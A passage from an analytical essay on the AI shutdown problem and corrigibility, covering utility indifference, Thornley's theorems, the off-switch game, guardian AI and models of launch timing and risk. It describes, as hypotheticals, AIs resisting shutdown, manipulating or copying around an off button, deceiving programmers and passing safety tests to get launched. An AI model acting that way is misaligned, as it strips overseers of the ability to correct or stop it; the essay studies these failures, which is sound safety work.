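- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
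- It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

Corrigibility is roughly a more detailed version of Good's "docile". An AI could have the wrong aims and still be corrigible, as long as it let people change them.

Soares and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, share his earlier preference for a machine that does not want to resist over one that wants to resist but cannot. They say that if a toaster design burns the bread, the designer should not fix it by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. They object to penalties for deception for the same reason, because an agent that would gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty does not cover.

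One test case is a button that tells an AI agent to shut down. Suppose the agent values its normal work at 10, and its makers add a reward for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the reward is 3, the agent would prefer that nobody press it. If the reward is 15, the agent would want someone to press it, and might deliberately do something harmful to make that happen. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it would have to be adjusted whenever the value the agent expects from its normal work changes.

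Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had suggested keeping the two sides equal through a method called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. Soares and colleagues analyse a version of this and find that the agent would shut down on command and would give up nothing to change the chance of the button being pressed. But the compensation causes other problems.

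For example, suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected result without a press would be 10. Its compensation for a press would also be 10, so it would get 10 either way. The agent prefers to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the toss. With more at stake, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they failed.

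The agent would also have no reason to make the things it builds obey the button. If it wrote the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it would not go to even slight trouble to make the machines stop when it did. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by separating the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which includes any subordinate agents. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear when an AI is halfway through a construction project. Stopping a crane immediately could injure someone, and dismantling the unfinished building might require part of the AI to keep running for days.

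### Thornley's theorems

These failures might come from one clumsy design, so Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves results about a wider class of agents. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement the problem would be easy, because a useless machine need not resist shutdown.

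His first theorem is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to stop it being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Most of the conditions are mild, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and favours better chances of getting what it prefers. The condition that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in itself is more open to challenge.

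The first theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such indifference would be rare. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long one, and find between zero and five facts in either. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it considers a short run with three facts exactly as good as a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with three. Each short outcome can therefore tie with at most one long outcome. At most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

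The third theorem concerns how much an agent would sacrifice to influence its shutdown button. A reasonably patient agent should prefer finding 101 facts in its second hour to finding 50 in its first. If its makers were going to switch it off after the first hour, it would give up those 50 facts to keep itself running and find the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it would sacrifice, and an agent with no patience would be nearly useless.

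Thornley doubts that the obvious remedy, training the agent to dislike tampering, would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers had tested. It might never block the button but still build a decoy, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of pressing it. An unusually great opportunity might also outweigh the dislike.

These theorems show which assumptions lead to trouble, and so which ones a designer might try to drop. Thornley hopes to drop the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. An agent with preferences only between runs of the same length would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts each contained. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes later work in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents in small grid-shaped worlds to choose at random between long and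 short runs, while collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents worse at their jobs. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or first press a button that delays shutdown and then collect a hundred. An ordinary agent takes the hundred. The trained agent delays shutdown only half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax", and doubts that anyone should accept them before there is better evidence that AIs would resist shutdown when it mattered. The complaint about lost performance is fair, but some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because a machine that gives up nothing to keep running will sometimes stop too early.

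*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps in an agent's preferences with the idea that the agent should be unsure what people want.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a game based on that idea. A robot whose goal is to do what is good for a particular human is uncertain whether an action would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

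Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to its human overseer with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she can reliably tell which case it is, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting her decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better not to disable its off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

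In general, if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot has a reason to let her switch it off because her decision is evidence about the action. A power cut caused by lightning would provide no such evidence, so the robot would not have this reason to accept it.

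People also make mistakes. Suppose the human gets it wrong with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows the good action only 1 − *e* of the time, which is worth 8 − 8*e*, and allows the bad one *e* of the time, which costs 4*e*. Waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*. That falls to 4 when *e* is one third, so with a less reliable human the robot does better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which ought not to offer its passenger a big red off switch. (In their own version, people err mainly when little is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive than a constant error rate does.)

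The robot also tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident that the action is good. The table keeps the same stakes and varies only that confidence.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Error rate above which it ignores her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

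The robot's confidence may be unjustified. A faulty machine that was 99 per cent sure a terrible plan was good would overrule anyone it expected to err more than about one time in fifty. Its makers would need the switch in just such a case. They could build it to be less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much doubt makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

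The machine's willingness to be stopped therefore depends on its uncertainty and on how good it thinks human judgement is. It also depends on the machine wanting what is good for the human, so the off switch in this game can supplement good aims but cannot replace them. A paperclip maker could be very unsure how to make the most paperclips and still learn nothing useful from a person who switched it off to save a forest.

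### Doubts about the game

Later writers have questioned the details of the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do whatever those beliefs and errors are. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows, and finds that a machine helping a perfectly rational person should then sometimes avoid being switched off. This matters more for a superintelligence than for a household robot, because the person at the switch would understand little of what the superintelligence knew.

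In the original game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from what she does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. More generally, a machine that thought it had learned all it could from people would have no reason to keep consulting them, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. The philosopher Sven Neth adds that an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn what people really prefer.

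An AI can also be uncertain about how to achieve its goal but have no doubt about the goal itself, even when its makers specified it wrongly. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The makers expect to correct it by showing that they are unhappy. Instead, the AI studies whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists being turned off because that would interrupt the treatment.

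Thorstad thinks the pessimists underrate how much a request to stop can achieve. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it wants to eat it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and an AI that cared about people at all would take that into account. Thornley argues that it may be hard to make an AI that always does what we want, but this does not show that the AI would ignore such a warning. Thorstad says his dog, too, sometimes disobeys him but would not seriously harm him.

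Thorstad is right that imperfect obedience is a long way from catastrophe, and that anyone who defends the strong form of the objection has to argue that one would lead to the other. He considers the experiments in which language models resisted shutdown too limited to show this. But his reply assumes an AI with at least some concern for people or their wishes, which a faulty first AI might lack. Dogs are also an unrepresentative example, because people have bred them for thousands of years to get along with us and have always been able to restrain them.

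### Is a correctable AI easier to build than a good one?

Some researchers try to make AI correctable because they think making it benevolent may be too hard. Thornley points out that human preferences are complex and no simple formula captures them in every situation. Getting an AI to stop on request looks like a much simpler goal. A working off switch would be useful even for an AI that had learned our wishes perfectly, since we might change our minds later and want to replace it.

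Paul Christiano has argued that a machine need not be perfectly corrigible at the start. If it roughly wants its makers to stay in control, it will help them find and repair its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. This would greatly ease the problem of the first try, because the makers would only need to get close enough. It is less clear how close that is, or whether they could tell a machine just outside the range from one inside it.

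*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposes an even simpler aim. The AI's only final goal would be for someone to shut it down, and its makers would arrange for it to reach that goal by doing useful work. If it became able to escape their control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI might threaten people to make them shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can prevent this. If they can, the design has the merit that its most likely failure is an AI that switches itself off too soon.

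The difficulties with the button are a reason for caution about all these proposals. A request to stop has to reach the machine without the machine having influenced it, and it has to cover everything the machine has built. Thornley thinks the idea of "button manipulation" may be too complex to train reliably. Still, correctability is a narrower goal than benevolence, and makers who achieve it can tolerate many mistakes about human values. Makers who aim directly for benevolence may have no way to recover from their mistakes.

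Even a correctable AI could be hostile to most people, if whoever was entitled to correct it wanted it to be.

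## Should it be built if the risk remains?

None of the replies so far removes the risk. Some optimists accept this and would build a superhuman AI anyway. They argue that people need its help against other dangers, that somebody will build one whatever careful developers do, or that a safe first AI could protect everyone from hostile ones that come later. How strong these arguments are depends on what would happen if careful developers held back.

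### Help against other dangers

Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He later wanted to change "survival" to "extinction". According to the book extract on Gizmodo, people who quote Good on the intelligence explosion almost always leave out this opening sentence. Good did not explain the claim at that point but went straight on to how to design the machine.

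In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that people should tackle AI before nanotechnology. Biotechnology, nuclear technology and nanotechnology are also dangerous, he wrote, but AI is the only dangerous technology that its makers could give a conscience. A friendly AI that worked on nanotechnology would develop defences and refuse to develop weapons, so success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He also warned against treating every risk of extinction as equally unacceptable. Someone who does so may reject a plan with a definite 20 per cent risk in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, even though the second plan's overall risk is about 86 per cent.

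In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also counts ordinary illness and old age among the dangers to weigh. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to a risky operation for a heart patient who will die without it, though probably not today. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use.

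The comparison is fair, but the size of the other dangers matters. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated them in *The Precipice* (2020). His figures for everything except AI, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen, add up to a roughly 9 per cent chance that humanity loses its future within a century. He put the chance from AI with the wrong aims at 10 per cent. These are guesses, as Ord says, but if they are about right, a superintelligence would bring a danger about as large as all those it might remove. Most of that danger would also come at launch, while the others are spread over a hundred years.

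People probably don't need a superhuman AI for this, either. Weaker systems might find treatments for ageing or design better vaccines, and Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-ageing therapy would be a reason to postpone superintelligence considerably. He doubts that such help will come quickly, because drugs need long clinical trials, and he thinks systems just short of superhuman ability could make the world more dangerous by spreading new bioweapons. Both points support a short wait once AI is nearly superhuman more than they support hurrying now.

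### If somebody will build it anyway

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because it followed from people's natural competitiveness and what the technology made possible. A government that banned automation would only ensure that someone else got it first. But he thought people could still influence how the singularity began, since "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things." On this view, careful people should try to be the ones who start it.

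Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had drawn the opposite conclusion in *Wired* in April 2000. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous, including intelligent robots. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's repeated use of "we". He wrote that a humanity united enough to relinquish AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, the United States and most other countries might ban it. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so AI would come within reach of countries outside the ban, then small groups, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. Delaying AI by a few years would then mean that people who had ignored the ban built it first. He challenged anyone who hoped to halt the progress of computing to start with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

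Yudkowsky has since changed sides. In their 2025 book, he and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing centres behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want a superintelligence to be built after a very long delay, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could guide the transition.

His old objection is weaker now, because inspectors could find the data centres behind today's leading systems much more easily than a hacker's basement. But researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power, so a ban that covered only large data centres would become less effective every year. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research on algorithms.

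The claim that somebody will build it anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers can each go slowly or rush. If both go slowly, the first superhuman AI carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If either rushes, the risk is 30 per cent. Each developer values success at 10 if its own AI comes first, success at 6 if its rival's does, and disaster at 0. A developer that rushes alone is certain to be first. If both rush or both go slowly, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows the average value a developer can expect in each case.

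| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| It rushes | 7.0 | 5.6 |

A developer does slightly better by going slowly if it expects its rival to go slowly, but it does better by rushing if it expects its rival to rush. Both are better off if they both go slowly, but being confident that the other will rush is enough to start a race. If each developer valued its rival's success at only 2, going slowly together would be worth 5.4 to each, while rushing when the other went slowly would still be worth 7. Each would then rush whatever it expected its rival to do, and only an enforceable agreement could stop them.

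The history of AI companies gives this worry some support. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control the technology. Several of its senior researchers later left and founded Anthropic, which says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-minded developers should be at the frontier. Each group hoped to be a careful leader, but each also added a competitor. Their research may have made AI safer, but it is hard to believe that they slowed its development.

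In 2001 Yudkowsky thought careful developers could compete with careless ones, because he expected work on friendliness to take at most a tenth as many hours as the rest of an AI project. He was less hopeful about a future in which developers had enough computing power to breed AIs by trial and error, because that would favor careless developers. In that case, he wrote, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that caution can delay developers more than he hoped, even without that much computing power.

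### The first AI as guardian

Even if careful developers come first and their AI is safe, people would still have to worry about the next one. Yudkowsky considered a future in which each new superintelligence runs its own community under its own rules. Most might be good, but he compared creating them to turning over a deck of cards, in which the ace of spades eventually turns up. An aggressive AI could then seize everyone who lacked a strong enough defence. But if defences were perfect, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a community whose ruler tortured them.

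Yudkowsky's solution was a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a single friendly AI that would manage the whole solar system much as an operating system manages a computer. People could do as they liked with what they owned, except harm others. If someone tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail. Yudkowsky presented this as his guess about what a friendly AI would choose, and said that its programmers should not decide the matter in advance.

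Others have taken up parts of this idea. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) mentions that one alleged motive for building a superintelligence is to crowd out a hostile one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the objection to its proposals that people need to prepare only for alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems.

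A guardian could greatly reduce the total risk. In the earlier example of fifty superhuman systems, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster was about 39 per cent. If the first system safely prevented anyone from building the rest, the risk would be 1 per cent. Even if giving it that much power made it ten times as dangerous, the total would be only 10 per cent.

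But a guardian AI would have to be able to find and stop a rival AI anywhere in the world, and a hostile AI with that ability could take over. Its makers would therefore have to be very sure of its aims before giving it the job, and the difficulties with testing described earlier are a reason to doubt they could be. Other governments would also have to trust it. A country that expected a rival power to switch on such a machine would have a strong reason to rush to build its own, or to attack first.

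### A kind master

Even a guardian with good aims would leave people dependent on its good will. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with a remark that *Life* magazine attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970: if we are lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks most writers on friendly AI worry about whether we would be lucky and overlook what is wrong with being a pet.

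Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without being forced to take the other's interests into account. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still a slave, because the master could start at any time. Democratic governments can interfere in people's lives without dominating them, because citizens can contest their decisions and eventually remove them. Pettit's test for this kind of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would try to please a superintelligence, much as dogs try to please their owners.

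An obvious reply is that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow accepts that AI can be useful in this way, but a superintelligence is usually assumed to be able to defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people could advise it but not overrule it. Its makers might instead try to guarantee that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow answers that if it could harm us whenever it wanted to, we would still depend on what it wanted, unless it were incapable of wanting to harm us. He doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, and says that permanently fixing its idea of our interests would be dangerous if the idea were slightly wrong. He concludes that we should reconsider doing the research at all.

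Sparrow has identified a real drawback that optimists tend to leave out, but it does not settle whether to build the machine. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept becoming an AI's pets. A person with a fatal illness could reasonably prefer living under a kind master to dying free. People are also not fully free now in Pettit's sense. For example, someone in a small country has no say over whether a distant government starts a nuclear war that would kill her.

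His objection is much stronger against a guardian than against superhuman AI in general. If an AI were corrigible, people could overrule it and it would not dominate them, though whoever controlled the off switch might dominate everyone else. But to protect people reliably from one another, a guardian would have to be hard to switch off, since otherwise someone could disable it and build a hostile AI. That would also make its decisions harder for people to contest.

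### Risk against delay

Most people who would build superhuman AI despite the risk do not insist on building it today, and most who object would accept it eventually. The practical question is often how long to wait. Suppose an AI that people build now brings disaster with probability *p*, and so succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If they wait *T* years and use the time to make it safer, the risk falls to *q*. But waiting has a cost, and only a share *s* of the value at stake survives each year. Waiting is then better as long as

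*s*<sup>*T*</sup> > (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*).

If waiting halves the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so people should be willing to wait until the value has shrunk to 89 per cent of what it was. How long that takes depends almost entirely on how much of that value they lose each year.

| Loss from each year of delay | *s* | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
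| 2.5 per cent | 0.975 | under 5 years |
| 1 per cent | 0.99 | about 12 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.999 | about 118 years |
| One part in a billion | 0.999999999 | about 118 million years |

The first row roughly fits someone who cares only about people alive today, who have about forty years left on average and so die at about 2.5 per cent a year. The last fits someone who hopes that civilisation will last a billion years and thinks a year's delay shortens that by only one year. Ord's estimates of the other dangers would raise this second person's figure to about 0.1 per cent, because each year of waiting would carry a small risk of losing everything in some other way. The argument that people need AI to survive belongs here, because the greater the other dangers are, the less delay is justified to make AI safe.

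The calculation also assumes that the delay makes AI safer. If nobody uses the time well, *q* equals *p* and any delay is a loss. If a delay lets a more reckless developer take the lead, *q* could be higher than *p*.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the last row of the table. He estimated that the group of galaxies around ours has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and could support about 10<sup>10</sup> people around each, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom argued that this is a reason for caution rather than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could hardly delay settlement by more than decades. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He advised utilitarians who count all future lives equally to concentrate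 on reducing that risk.

In his 2026 paper, he considers what would be best for people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk *p* below 97 per cent, because (1 − *p*) × 1,400 would then be more than 40. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

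When waiting is possible, Bostrom's conclusions are less extreme. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year and derives a formula for the best launch date. The formula gives the following waits.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
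| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits come when the danger is great and research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting. If it is very slow, too many die before it helps.

If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, people should launch the AI once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, because near that level the gain and loss from waiting another year are about equal. At a risk of 20 per cent, another year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes in that year, and four fifths of them, or 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived a launch.

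Someone who counts future generations would instead weigh the risk from superintelligence against the risk that some other catastrophe ends civilisation first, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) does. If that other risk is 0.1 per cent a year and AI risk again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when AI risk drops just below 1 per cent, after about 29 years, compared with eight months on Bostrom's assumptions for living people.

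Bostrom has therefore not simply changed his mind. His 2003 paper already said that someone who cared mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people might die of old age before the benefits arrived. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had also planned to analyse the problem from the other point of view, but left that out for length and might never write it. The 2026 paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, drops much of this caution in the headline of his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026), which says that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it".

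In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the support for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and says that the race to superintelligence affects his chances of reaching 65. At his age, he is among the people Bostrom's argument is supposed to help, though not among those it helps most. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, then under his formula someone with ten years left should accept a risk of about 48 per cent, and someone with sixty years left about 13 per cent. Both would be subject to the same launch date, and no date could suit them both.

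Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the gains and losses are distributed. An AI that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would slightly raise the average, from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would call that a benefit to existing people. Bostrom partly allows for such doubts in a later version of the model, where extra years matter less to people who already have many. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. The adjustment he takes from health economics is enough to reject the coin toss, but it makes little difference to the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. That limit falls only from 97 to about 93 per cent, if people value later years as much as earlier ones. I think the figure reflects the enormous benefit Bostrom assumes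 more than the risk people should accept.

### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones examined a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but the main benefit in his basic model is wealth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it whenever they like and keep their gains. At the start, they value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

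Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as 10 per cent more consumption outweighs a 1 per cent chance of death. People should therefore stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. As they get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less, so they eventually reach that point. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they reach it after 40 years. By then, consumption will have grown about 55-fold, and the chance that everyone has died is about one in three.

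This result depends heavily on how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If it shrinks faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, people should stop after only four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Bostrom notes this sensitivity in his summary of Jones's work, and adds that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also makes people live longer, since extra years of healthy life can remain valuable even when people are so rich that more money matters little to them. Anyone who would accept a high risk for the sake of existing people therefore has to be fairly confident that superintelligence would bring very long lives as well as wealth.

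### How large is the risk?

Experts disagree widely about *p*. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of researchers about the long-run effects of human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposting of the results, reports that respondents on average gave an 18 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group drawn from the most cited AI researchers gave it 8 per cent.

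Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate was 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Researchers asked specifically about this happening because people failed to control advanced AI gave a median of 10 per cent. This narrower possibility cannot be more likely, so the wording of the question evidently affects the answers a good deal. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median of 3 per cent for AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38 per cent.

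Individual estimates vary even more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. All these estimates predate the attack on Hugging Face.

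These estimates also measure different risks. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that people survive, and the forecasts for 2100 allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by then. Most respondents presumably expect developers to take some precautions first. The *p* in the calculation is the risk of building now, without further safety work, so it could be considerably higher than the survey figures.

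These differences help explain why people who share the same values recommend such different policies. Suppose a delay would halve the risk and each year of waiting reduces the value at stake by 0.1 per cent. At a risk of 0.4 per cent, the delay is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about two years. At 5 per cent the limit is about 26 years, and at 95 per cent it is more than two thousand.

The estimates also give developers reason to doubt that better safety research will always help. Binder points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. Suppose such a developer would accept a 50 per cent risk but not 60 per cent. If a discovery lowered the risk from 60 to 40 per cent, the developer would launch, and the risk to humanity would rise from zero to 40 per cent.

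### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Earlier in the year Häggström had criticised both Amodei and Bostrom for arguing in favour of acceleration.

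Independent evaluators could help in a race like the one between the two developers above. If each would go slowly as long as it trusted the other to do the same, having evaluators check on both may be enough. But evaluators can't slow down a developer that would rather rush whatever its rivals do. Coordinating the pace is therefore the harder and more important part of Amodei's proposal, and it needs the agreement of companies and governments that have so far been less willing to give it.

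According to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back a model by itself, but each delay gives its rivals time to catch up, so it will struggle to sustain long delays. President Trump opposed any slowdown. CBS News reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

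Bostrom offers better arguments against a pause than either of these, listing more than a dozen ways in which one could backfire. If a pause came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it mattered more. Work could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden afterwards. A worldwide ban would need strong enforcement, which could outlast its purpose or help to create a totalitarian government. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, and some are incompatible, since a ban too weak to stop anyone would not also be so strong that it could never be ended.

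Bostrom prefers to move quickly towards human-level AI and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down once the easiest improvements have been made, so he thinks a pause of some months or a few years at that point would achieve more than the same time spent earlier. He thinks the least risky way to pause is for the leading developer to give up part of its lead, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. However, the leading developers are now only a few months apart, so such a pause would probably be short.

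A late pause also depends on test results that reflect the system's real risk. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20 per cent risk of causing catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test, and one with an 80 per cent risk has an 80 per cent chance. People launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But an AI that recognised the tests and wanted to be launched could pass nearly all of them, however dangerous it was, and its makers would then cut the pause short.
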